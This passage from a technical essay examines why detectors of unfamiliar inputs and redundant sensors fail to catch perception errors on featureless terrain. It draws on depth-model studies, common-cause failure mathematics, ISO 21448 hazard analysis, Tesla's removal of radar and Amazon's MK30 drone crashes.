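| Unfamiliar | Red gravel, after training only on grey gravel | Fresh snow under cloud, after training without snow |

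A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would correctly accept the familiar gravel and flag the snow. It would also flag the red gravel, which is a false alarm if the network can track it. But it would miss the failure on the familiar sand, where the image has too little texture for anyone to recover the motion. Training on more sand would make the sand more familiar without adding texture to the image.

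### Four common detectors

- **Softmax confidence.** A classifier gives each class a score s and turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e^s by the sum of e^s over all classes. The monitor flags an image if the largest probability is below a threshold. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a largest probability of 94 percent, while scores of 1.2, 1 and 0.9 give 39 percent.
- **Ensembles.** Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting values. The monitor runs them all on the new image and flags it if their outputs disagree.
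- **Distance in feature space.** A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, before it computes an output. The monitor stores these lists for the training images and flags a new image if its list is far from all of them.
- **Reconstruction error.** A second network learns to compress training images into a short code and rebuild them. The monitor flags an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

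Detectors based on classifier confidence, ensemble disagreement or distance in feature space can all accept images of familiar sand. A classifier may be correct and 99 percent confident that the ground is sand, but this does not help to measure speed. The networks in an ensemble may agree because they have all learned the same average speed for sand. In feature space, a new sand image has thousands of close neighbours.

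Reconstruction error can be lower for a nearly blank image than for a detailed one. Suppose the brightness of a sand image typically varies by 2 grey levels around its average. A reconstruction that was uniformly grey at that average would typically be off by 2 levels. Gravel might vary by 40 levels, so a network that reproduced 90 percent of that variation would still be off by 4. The monitor would rate the sand as more normal than the gravel.

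Density models, which estimate how probable an image is given the training data, have a similar bias. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trained two such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on images of a single colour. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The two models scored 0.024 and 0.006, so they almost always rated the blank images as more probable than real photographs. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) and *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) report the same bias in newer types of image generator.

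Serrà and colleagues corrected for image simplicity by comparing the model with an ordinary image compressor. Their score is the number of bits the model needs to describe the image minus the number the compressor needs. A blank image takes the compressor very few bits, so it gets a high score if the model was not trained on blank images. With this correction, the AUROC rose to 1. However, a model trained on blank images would describe them in few bits too, so the score would probably not flag featureless sand if the training data included similar images.

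### High confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that softmax confidence can fail badly on extreme inputs. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies a linear formula in each.

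If we multiply all of an input's values by larger and larger numbers, the input eventually stays in one region, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, every class score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, and the confidence approaches 100 percent. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent confidence, a gap of 5 gives 99.3 percent, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 percent.

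Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Bare sand is not an extreme input either, because an even grey lies near the middle of the range. But Hein and colleagues also found high confidence on real images. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95 percent on its own test photographs, 80 percent on photographs of house numbers and 83 percent on smoothed noise. Guessing evenly among the ten classes would give 10 percent. The network's average confidence was 100 percent on its own test photographs after they were altered in a deliberate attack.

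The researchers then trained the network to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence. Average confidence fell to 10 percent on ordinary noise and 26 percent on images of house numbers, and the error rate on the original task did not rise. On photographs of other animals and objects, which look much more like the training data, average confidence stayed at 76 percent.

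### When a detector can be learned

A detector usually has to learn from familiar inputs alone, because nobody can collect examples of every unfamiliar input it might receive. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when this is possible. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error rate approaches the best achievable rate as the training data grow, for any unfamiliar inputs within a specified range of cases.

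*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) proves that detection is not learnable in general if the same input can come from both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. For example, suppose 10 percent of familiar images and 40 percent of unfamiliar ones are an identical plain grey. If unfamiliar conditions make up 1 percent of all inputs, accepting grey images as familiar causes errors on 0.4 percent of inputs, and rejecting them causes errors on 9.9 percent. If unfamiliar conditions make up half of all inputs, accepting causes 20 percent errors and rejecting causes 5 percent. The best rule therefore depends on how common unfamiliar conditions are, which a detector cannot learn from familiar training data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) also gives impossibility results for AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, so choosing a better threshold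 does not solve the problem.

Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap. But Fang and colleagues also found cases where it can be learned, such as when the two kinds of images differ clearly in both content and style. They conclude that no single algorithm will work in every case.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more optimistic result by dropping the requirement that one fixed amount of training data be enough for every case. Detection is then learnable if unfamiliar inputs always stay at least a certain distance from familiar ones, though a lack of overlap alone still isn't enough. Real data may often have such a gap, which could explain why detectors do better in practice than the theory suggests. This doesn't help with familiar sand, because even a perfect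 detector of unfamiliar inputs should accept it.

### Whether the input harms the task

Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a monitor by its effect on the whole machine. A delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar kind of bird far away will probably come to no harm, but it may crash if it fails to detect a nearby tree, even an ordinary one.

Errors during one flight tend to occur together. A network may have trained on a shuffled mix of weather, but a drone usually meets one kind of weather per flight, so darkness or fog can cause a long run of misses.

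Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose testing monitors on whether they discard a network's wrong predictions. They call an input out-of-model-scope if the network gets it wrong, and found that the monitor that best recognizes unfamiliar inputs may not be the best at catching errors. Even the training data often contain inputs that the network misclassifies (*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, 2024).

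Detecting unfamiliar images can be very different from detecting errors. Suppose a network processes 900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones, and gets 45 of the familiar and 40 of the unfamiliar images wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag all 100 unfamiliar ones. It would catch 40 of the 85 errors, miss the other 45 and discard 60 correct predictions.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks for the information a task requires. Their network locates the four corners of a runway in images from an approaching aircraft.

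1. The network divides the image into 256 patches and computes 384 numbers for each.
2. The researchers describe these numbers as combinations of 512 recurring patterns, using up to eight at a time.
3. They classify a pattern as relevant to the task if it occurs about equally often in images from two simulators and two satellite image sources. Runway edges appear in all four sources, whereas colours and rendering artefacts vary.
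4. The monitor checks which patterns are present in the parts of the image that the network relied on. It rejects the prediction by default and accepts it only if enough useful patterns are present.

To test it, Valentin and colleagues cut windows from the same images, some containing the runway and others with all four of its corners outside the frame. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 of the 512 patterns, and 78 percent of those belonged to the relevant half.

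The two kinds of window had similar light and scenery, so the test came close to the case of familiar sand. It was easier in some ways, because the monitor had been trained on examples with and without a runway, and a missing runway is much more obvious than a blurred one. The monitor might therefore accept a hazy image in which the runway is recognizable but its corners are too blurred to use. An error of more than two pixels in the corners can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. Eigenvalue tests already measure the relevant information more directly for motion over the ground.

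### Tests in fog, darkness and backlight

*Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) describes ODiSAR, a monitor that combines forecasts, reconstruction error and an estimate of its own uncertainty. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.98 on an autonomous vessel and 0.96 on a mobile robot. The researchers leave cameras and laser scanners for future work, so we can infer little from these figures about how the monitor would perform on bare ground or in fog.

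An object detector discards detections whose confidence falls below a threshold, and the best threshold depends on the conditions. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) describes a monitor trained to adjust the threshold to the current image quality, though fog remained difficult. The researchers measured the change in F1, a score between 0 and 1 that drops when the detector misses objects or reports false ones, relative to a fixed threshold suited to clear images.

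| Image problem | Change in F1, monitor trained on this problem | Change in F1, monitor not trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Glass blur | +0.066 | +0.032 |
| Fog | −0.003 | −0.006 |

Training the monitor on examples of glass blur doubled the benefit, but training it on fog only reduced the loss. Across 4,950 foggy variants, the monitor set the threshold too low, so the detector found more objects but reported too many false ones. The loss was tiny, and a better monitor might avoid it.

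Monitoring the visual estimator's reported uncertainty worked better on a walking robot. In *Online Learning of Robust Legged Odometry with Minimal Exteroceptive Supervision* (2026), the robot walked down a well-lit hallway while a small network learned to estimate the robot's speed from body sensors, using the camera's estimates as a guide. At a blank wall, the visual system briefly lost its features and then recovered. On the way back, the lights were off and a bright window shone into the camera. The visual system's uncertainty grew, so the software switched to the body sensors, and its final position estimate was much closer to the true endpoint than the estimate from the camera alone. An overconfident visual estimator would have prevented the switch, because its uncertainty would not have grown in time.

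### Depth models in front of blank surfaces

A network can estimate the distance to every pixel from a single image by using cues such as the sizes of familiar objects. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, tested 11 recent depth models on 4,406 images of everyday scenes. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had an estimated distance within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The best model's failure rate averaged 7.7 percent across seven datasets. In 79 percent of all failures, the model got the shape of the scene right and only the overall scale wrong.

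One dataset allowed a nearly controlled comparison because a robot arm carried a camera along the same path past a table twice, once with objects on the table and once with the table empty. Across 371 matched pairs of images, the models failed on 30 percent of the images with objects and 49 percent of those without. The objects reduced the average scale error of ten of the 11 models and also improved the estimated distances to the background. All 11 models failed on ten of the empty-table images. On those, MoGe-2, one of the most accurate models, overestimated the distance by a factor of 1.6 to 4.

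The researchers also used recordings of flat and zigzag boards, some plain and some covered with posters. The models failed on 60 to 84 percent of these images. After a single correction to the scale of each image, 10 of the 11 models put at least 97 percent of the pixels within the tolerance. In an ordinary office filmed with the same camera, the models put 84 to 96 percent of the pixels within the tolerance without correction.

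On the four recordings with posters, the models typically underestimated the distance by a factor of about 2, and their scale errors were mostly larger than on plain boards. A poster gives a feature tracker plenty of detail to track, but it can be any size, so it may cause errors in a network that infers distance from size. The recordings with and without posters were separate, so other differences between them could have contributed.

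Ensembles would have trouble detecting such errors. Where at least six of the 11 models failed, an average of 92 percent of the failing models erred in the same direction. On the boards, differences between recordings explained 84 percent of the variation in the models' average scale errors, while differences between models explained only 7 percent. Even networks with different designs and training data can share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the distance is right.

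Bare walls and empty tables are common, and these models learned from large mixtures of images, so unfamiliarity probably does not explain most of the failures on such scenes. However, Jiang and colleagues did not measure how familiar each image was.

It is also easy to attribute too many errors to blank surfaces. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) built software that labels the likely cause of errors in depth images. On one model, regions labelled "textureless" made up 65 percent of the failing area. But when they checked this label against annotations of walls and ceilings, the AUROC was only 0.58 on real images and 0.50 on synthetic ones, which is close to guessing. Walls and ceilings only roughly represent blank surfaces, so the check does not rule out blank surfaces as a cause. The comparison of full and empty tables is stronger evidence because the viewpoint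 and background stayed the same.

### Can enough training data solve the problem?

According to *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), early depth models worked poorly outside the kinds of scene they had trained on. Researchers now train large models on vast and varied datasets. Sinha and colleagues report that larger models and more diverse data often bring the biggest improvements under new conditions. The argument for more data is that networks fail on unfamiliar inputs, so enough data should eventually prevent the failures by making more inputs familiar.

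This conclusion also assumes that the image determines the answer. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a blank wall that may be 1 metre or 5 metres away. If both distances are equally common and the images are identical, any single answer will be badly wrong at least half the time. Adding a billion photographs would not reduce this error, because both distances would still be equally common.

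Suppose a network estimates the sideways velocity of a drone over perfectly bare sand, and the drone drifts left at 1 m/s on half its flights and right at 1 m/s on the other half. The output with the smallest average squared error is zero, which is wrong by 1 m/s every time. In general, a network minimizes its average squared error by outputting the average of the answers that fit its input, and the spread of those answers remains as error.

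With enough examples of sand paired with the true speeds, the network can still learn how large that spread is and report an uncertainty of 1 m/s, just as the odometry networks described earlier learned the uncertainty of their matches. A monitor could then reject the estimate even though the image is familiar. However, the training has to include the true speeds or distances. *UM-Depth* (2025) warns that a network trained only by comparing images may treat wrong distances on blank surfaces as correct and reinforce them, so more data of that kind could make the errors worse.

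A network that guesses a drone's velocity can be nearly right on most flights and still fail when the drone most needs a measurement. Suppose the drone is almost still on 99 percent of its flights, with a typical speed of 0.1 m/s, and drifts at 1 m/s on the remaining 1 percent. A network that always outputs zero over sand has a typical error of √(0.99 × 0.1² + 0.01 × 1²), or 0.14 m/s, across all flights, and it can learn to output exactly that uncertainty. On the rare flight with a real drift, however, its error is about seven times the uncertainty it reports.

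A depth model's guess can be mistaken for knowledge, as the results for MetricAnything-DepthMap illustrate. It was right on 154 of the 165 table images that at least nine of the 11 models got wrong. On that dataset, it tended to underestimate distances, while all the other models overestimated them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that its success does not show that it obtained the scale from the image. Adding objects to the table slightly increased its average scale error.

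A stronger reply is that people may call an image uninformative when it contains information their method can't use. A trained network can infer the scale of a room from a chair of ordinary size, but software that only tracks corners cannot. Learning can also improve the tracking itself. *Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?* (2026) reports that replacing the hand-designed matching in ORB-SLAM3, an established system, with a learned version raised its accuracy to the level of fully learned systems. Adding learned uncertainty made little further difference.

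Even very faint texture may be enough to measure motion if the software uses the whole image. Suppose the sand's brightness changes by 0.1 grey levels per pixel in each direction and the camera noise is 2 levels. By the formula used earlier for a striped wall, a 21-by-21-pixel patch gives the image shift to within about 1 pixel, which is nearly useless, while all 307,200 pixels of a 640-by-480 image give it to within 0.04 pixels. This assumes that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and that nothing else disturbs the image. Dust on the lens, which stays in the same place, could easily outweigh such a faint signal and make the drone appear stationary.

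More data and better networks can therefore reduce the number of uninformative images, but cannot eliminate them. A drone in complete darkness gets no information about its motion from an ordinary camera, however well trained its network is. Some tests succeed because the surroundings supply the missing information. In *Perception-Aware Autonomous Exploration in Feature-Limited Environments* (2026), a drone explored a room with mostly black, featureless walls, and its position error stayed below 1.1 metres in all six trials. The good features were concentrated on textured obstacles, and the average error was smaller in the layout with more of these obstacles.

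When an image leaves only one quantity undetermined, a single measurement can help more than any amount of training. For example, if a depth network gets the shape of a blank wall right, one rangefinder reading is enough to correct the distance of every pixel.

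## Reliability and redundancy when no part is broken

Adding a rangefinder to a depth network is a form of redundancy, which means using more equipment than a task needs so that the machine can survive a failure. Engineers usually calculate the benefit of redundancy from how often parts break. Ingenuity's camera and the rangefinder on ispace's first lander were working when the accidents happened, so this calculation does not count accidents of that kind.

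### What failure rates leave out

Suppose a drone has a camera, a rangefinder, an inertial unit and a flight computer, and each breaks on average once in 100,000 hours. On a half-hour flight, the chance that at least one of them breaks is about 1 in 50,000. With a spare for every part, the chance of losing both copies of any part falls to about 1 in 10 billion. Now suppose that 1 percent of flights cross ground with too little detail for the camera to track, and that the drone crashes on a tenth of those. That is one crash in 1,000 flights, fifty times the chance of a part breaking on a drone without spares. The spares don't reduce this crash rate, because the second camera photographs the same ground.

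*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) applies probability even to software that always makes the same mistake when given the same images. The failure is certain once the circumstances are fixed, but nobody can predict which circumstances the machine will meet. The paper defines a demand as everything the system receives during one use, and gives every possible demand a probability. The chance of failure is the total probability of the demands that the software handles wrongly. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is a total of this kind, though in practice engineers rarely know how probable each demand is or which ones the software handles wrongly.

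Testing for broken parts is still worthwhile. Amazon says its engineers use software to stop a motor, speed controller or propeller on the MK30 delivery drone in flight, and to disable the main flight computer, to check that the drone can cope. The company also keeps a list of environmental hazards, from hail to toys left in a customer's backyard. Engineers can check a list of parts against the drawings, but they have no such reference for the hazards, so that list depends on what the team has experienced or can imagine.

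### Functional insufficiency and the operational design domain

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault. These hazards come from functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification of what the vehicle should do or limits in how well its sensors and software perform. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but its concepts also fit drones and landers.

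A functional insufficiency can be harmless for years until the vehicle meets a triggering condition. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* describes this as a specific condition in a driving scenario that initiates a reaction by the system, possibly leading to a hazardous event. Ingenuity's tracker had needed texture since the first flight, and the triggering condition was the sand the helicopter reached almost three years later. On ispace's lander, the insufficiency was a rule that treated a large disagreement as a broken sensor, and the triggering condition was the crater rim. Recording both the insufficiency and the triggering condition also avoids arguing over whether the design or the terrain was to blame.

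The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which designers specify that a system should work. For a small drone, it might be daylight, wind below 10 m/s, slopes below 5 degrees, and at least 50 trackable points per image from the planned height. Designers choose the domain, but environmental assumptions follow from the physics of the sensing method. The design is sound only if those assumptions hold everywhere in the domain.

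The definition of an operating domain can omit an assumption that the original site happened to satisfy. NASA chose Ingenuity's airfield because it was flat and unobstructed, and the site happened to have pebbles that gave the camera texture to track. Some conditions are also hard to check in advance. Planners can measure slopes from an elevation map, but to count trackable points they need images about as sharp as the drone's own.

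### A hazard entry for "ground without texture"

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst records how each part of a machine can fail and what would follow. For a camera, the analyst might write "no image", "frozen image" and "blurred image", but would not include a sharp image of blank sand, because a camera that produces one has not failed.

Ansys' *Safety of the Intended Function (SOTIF)*, a manual for safety-analysis software, describes a way to include such cases. The analyst uses guidewords, which are standard prompts such as "no", "less" or "other than", to look for limitations as well as failures. Each limitation gets a triggering condition, and the analyst can then enter both as causes in the FMEA. For the function "track points on the ground", "no" might suggest smooth sand, and "other than" might suggest points on a moving shadow. The resulting entry could look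 like this:

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Measure horizontal speed with the downward camera |
| Limitation | The tracker finds too few distinctive points where brightness is nearly uniform |
| Triggering condition | Smooth sand, fresh snow or still water in most of the image for more than 3 seconds |
| Broken part | None |
| Effect | Inertial sensors alone supply the speed, and its error grows |
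| Hazard | Touchdown above the sideways speed limit |
| Possible warning | Low point count or small eigenvalues |
| Possible measures | Avoid such ground, shorten the exposure, or add a speed sensor that needs no texture |

The same information can go into a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In one branch, the camera breaks and nothing replaces it. In another, the ground is bland, the exposure lasts too long, and no other sensor measures speed. The second branch requires all three conditions, so removing any one prevents the accident by that route.

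A hazard analysis can include only conditions that somebody has thought of. ISO 21448 therefore has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. According to ASAM, developers must show that the likelihood of meeting further unsafe scenarios is low enough. Much of the evidence has to come from driving or flying the machine.

### What seventy flights prove

Ingenuity survived its first 70 flights. If every flight has the same probability p of destroying the helicopter, independently of the others, the chance of 70 flights without a loss is (1 − p)⁷⁰. This equals 5 percent when p is 4.2 percent and is lower for any larger p, so the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 4.2 percent. For n flights without a loss, the bound is roughly 3/n, which here gives 4.3 percent.

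The bound is weak despite the helicopter's flight record. At a loss rate of 4.2 percent per flight, the helicopter would have about a one in three chance of surviving another 25 flights. The true rate could be far lower, but 70 flights are too few to show it.

Even this bound holds only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and colleagues point out that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment, and that tests predict it only if they represent the demands of actual use. Suppose a helicopter has a 1 in 10 chance of being lost on each flight over sand and a 1 in 10,000 chance on each flight over pebbles. If 1 percent of its flights cross sand, the overall loss rate is 0.11 percent, and the helicopter has a 93 percent chance of completing 70 flights. If half of its later flights cross sand, the same helicopter's loss rate rises to 5 percent, about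 45 times as high.

Counting flights by terrain gives a less misleading bound. If only two of the 70 flights had crossed bare sand, the upper bound for sand would be 78 percent. If none had, the record would give no bound for sand.

As Ingenuity flew higher, faster and over new ground, it completed more flights, but fewer of them were relevant to the next one. ispace's change of landing site similarly reduced the value of its earlier simulations. After flying the MK30 in Arizona's desert, Amazon discovered that dust could interfere with the drone's altitude sensors, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. A software update can also make earlier results less relevant, because they came from a different program.

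Counting only losses also discards useful evidence, because Flight 70, on which Ingenuity's navigation was starting to have trouble, counts the same as an easy flight over gravel. The lowest number of tracked points on each flight would have shown how close the helicopter had come to its limit.

For very strict requirements, even perfectly representative testing takes too long. Littlewood and colleagues cite a requirement for airliner flight controls that engineers usually express as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this by the 3/n rule would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain had a much milder requirement of one failure in 10,000 demands, but demonstrating even that would take 30,000 successful tests.

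Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that engineers can calculate a redundant system's failure rate by multiplying the rates of its channels only if the channels fail independently. If three independent channels each fail once in 1,000 uses, all three fail together once in a billion. Tests cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, for the same reason that they cannot establish the rates themselves.

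### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when several components or channels fail together for the same reason. A channel here is a complete path from a sensor's input to a usable output. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, explain that redundant channels protect a system against physical failures in any one of them, but not against a design fault they all share. Nuclear plants therefore commonly use protection channels of different designs, each of which reads the plant data separately and can trigger a shutdown.

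The mathematics comes from software research. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked how often separately written programs for the same task would fail together. Let θ be the share of all such programs that fail on a particular input. This measures the input's difficulty. If an engineer picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

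P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E[θ] is the average difficulty and Var(θ) is its variance. Independence predicts only the first term. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. Programmers who never speak to each other will still tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

A shared condition can make two coins land tails together more often than independence predicts. Under one condition, each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, and under another the chance is 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence predicts two tails with a probability of 0.25. The actual probability is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2, or 0.26.

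The difference is much larger for rare conditions. Suppose 1 percent of a drone's missions cross bland terrain, and each of its two navigation channels fails on a tenth of those missions and on no others.

1. Each channel fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of all missions, or 1 in 1,000.
2. Independence predicts a joint failure on 0.001² of missions, or 1 in a million.
3. On bland terrain, both channels fail with a probability of 0.1², or 1 in 100.
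4. Bland terrain occurs on 1 percent of missions, so the actual rate of joint failure is 1 in 10,000.

The second channel makes a complete failure ten times rarer, but an engineer who assumed independence would expect it to be a thousand times rarer. Even this tenfold improvement assumes that the channels fail independently once the drone is over the sand. Two identical cameras mounted side by side would usually fail over the same patch. If they always did, the joint failure rate would be 1 in 1,000, the same as with one camera.

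Adding channels improves reliability less than it would if the channels failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which a single program fails on 2 in 10,000 inputs and several programs decide by majority vote. Five programs cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if their failures had been independent. Getting the rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, whereas five would have been enough with independent failures.

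Voting can make failure more likely than it is with a single channel. If three channels fail independently, each with a 60 percent chance of failing over some terrain, at least two of them fail there 65 percent of the time. As engineers add channels, the chance that most of them fail approaches 100 percent. Adding similar sensors therefore cannot reduce the failure rate below the share of missions on which most of them fail.

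### Programs that failed together

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 programmers worked separately, using the same specification, to write programs that decided from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the main trial of a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, chiefly in the geometry.

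In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used 69 combinations of agent software, AI model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115, which is 29 standard deviations lower.

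Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three failed 131 times. If the failures had been independent, a group would have averaged less than one failure. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, but the rest averaged about 416 failures each. That is slightly more than a single program, so voting gave those groups almost no protection.

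Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An environmental assumption missing from a drone's specification could cause errors in the same way. If the specification omits bare sand, several teams could write different trackers that all need texture.

Redundant programs are somewhat less likely to fail together when they have different origins. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) compared solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve AI models. Groups of three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44 percent. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figure fell below 30 percent.

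### Copies and sensors with different needs

A second identical camera protects a drone against a cracked lens or a loose cable. To protect it against bare ground, the second sensor must need something else from the surroundings. The mathematics changes slightly in this case. Let θ_A and θ_B be the chances that two different kinds of channel fail in the same surroundings. Their joint failure rate is

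P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where the covariance is positive if the two channels tend to find the same surroundings difficult. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that what is difficult for one method may be easy for another. If the covariance is negative, the channels fail together even less often than independence predicts.

For example, a drone might combine its camera with a laser instrument that measures speed from light reflected by the ground. The camera fails on a tenth of missions over smooth sand, and the laser fails on a tenth of missions over still water. Sand and water each occur on 1 percent of missions, and no mission includes both. Each sensor therefore fails on 1 mission in 1,000, and the two never fail together.

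A rare shared condition can undo this. Suppose thick dust occurs on 1 mission in 1,000 and blocks each sensor half the time. Both then fail on 1 mission in 4,000, which is worse than the two similar channels in the earlier example. Dust affects both sensors because both need light to pass through clear air. Replacing the laser with a radar would remove most of the shared risk, because radio waves pass through dust much better than light does. Designers therefore have to compare what each sensor needs from its surroundings, since instruments with different names and makers can depend on the same thing.

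The field tests of underground robots described earlier support combining different types of sensors. Systems that added a camera or wheel measurements to a laser scanner did far better in tunnels than those that didn't. A second laser scanner would have had the same problem as the first because it would have measured the same smooth walls.

Hulchuk and colleagues mention systems such as R3LIVE, which combine laser, camera and inertial data without first checking for degeneracy. This can work if the software weights the sensors correctly. An added sensor may also be unreliable in some underground conditions, such as darkness for a camera or slippery ground for wheel odometry.

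### The dispute over Tesla's radar

Supporters of camera-only driving systems, such as the one Tesla adopted when it dropped radar, argue that a second type of sensor creates conflicts. If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera does not, the software has to choose between them. Radar locates objects less precisely than a camera, so a metal sign or a bridge may register as a stopped car. If the software followed the radar, the car would then brake for no reason, which can cause a crash.

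A hypothetical example shows that this objection is serious. Suppose that in fog the camera and the radar each independently miss 10 percent of stopped vehicles. The camera reports a false obstacle once every 10,000 km, and the radar once every 1,000 km.

| Rule | Vehicles missed in fog | False braking per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 1 |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 11 |
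| Brake only if both report one | 19% | Close to 0 |

Neither simple rule is better than the camera in both respects. On ispace's first lander, two sources disagreed and the software discarded the correct one.

The argument for radar is that different sensors can each work in conditions where the other fails. Fog scatters visible light far more than the longer waves of a car's radar, and radar also directly measures how fast the gap to another vehicle is closing. Software can avoid most of the false braking if it brakes on the radar signal alone only in fog. The car in the example would then miss 1 percent of stopped vehicles in fog. If fog makes up 0.5 percent of driving, its false braking would rise only from 1 to 1.05 events per 10,000 km.

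This solution requires the car to recognize fog, and NHTSA's concern is that Tesla's system failed to recognize poor visibility. A radar could help here too, because if it repeatedly detects vehicles that the camera does not, the camera's view may be poor. Removing the radar eliminates the disagreement, but the camera still misses the same vehicles and the software has one less way to detect this. The objection about conflicts is therefore a good reason to avoid crude rules for combining sensors, but it does little to justify using only one kind.

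Tesla's own test data could show how much the radar helped. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked for any validation in poor visibility from before and after the switch to cameras. It asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed. NHTSA also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using vision alone.

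The document's contents are not public, and its title alone does not establish what Tesla's engineers found. There also appears to be no public comparison of the same cars with and without radar in fog. The nine crashes under investigation cannot substitute for that comparison, because nobody knows whether radar would have detected the obstacle in each case or whether the software would have acted on it.

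### Two Amazon drones in four minutes

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones shut off their propellers in mid-air at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The first drone had dropped a package and was starting to land when it cut power at a height of 66 metres. Four minutes later, the second cut power at 56 metres.

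The software on both drones had wrongly classified them as being on the ground. The NTSB attributed this to an incorrect altitude reading from newly installed software, according to DroneDJ (2025). RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, which reproduces the NTSB's record of one of the crashes, lists the probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

Accounts of the weather conflict. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and, citing NTSB documents, that the update had made their laser altitude sensors more prone to error in rain. But FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The crash record does not settle the question, because it lists conditions suitable for visual flight, which can include light rain. If it was dry, the crashes were an ordinary software failure and reveal little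 about the environment. They are still a clear example of common-cause failure, since both drones ran the new software.

A fleet of identical drones can lose several aircraft to one cause, even if each drone has plenty of backup parts. Independent failures would almost never happen close together. If false landing signals occurred independently on 1 in 10,000 flights, the chance of one on both of two given flights would be 1 in 100 million. In October 2025, two MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, the second while the crane's operator was investigating the first impact. FLYING reports that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association considered this a sign of a systemic problem.

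The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, detected landings with a laser altitude sensor and two squat switches, metal prongs that the ground pushes in at touchdown. One of Bloomberg's sources said that the drone confirmed a landing only when two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. The reason is unclear, but one source suggested that they mattered less because the MK30 drops packages from the air, whereas Amazon had designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' backyards.

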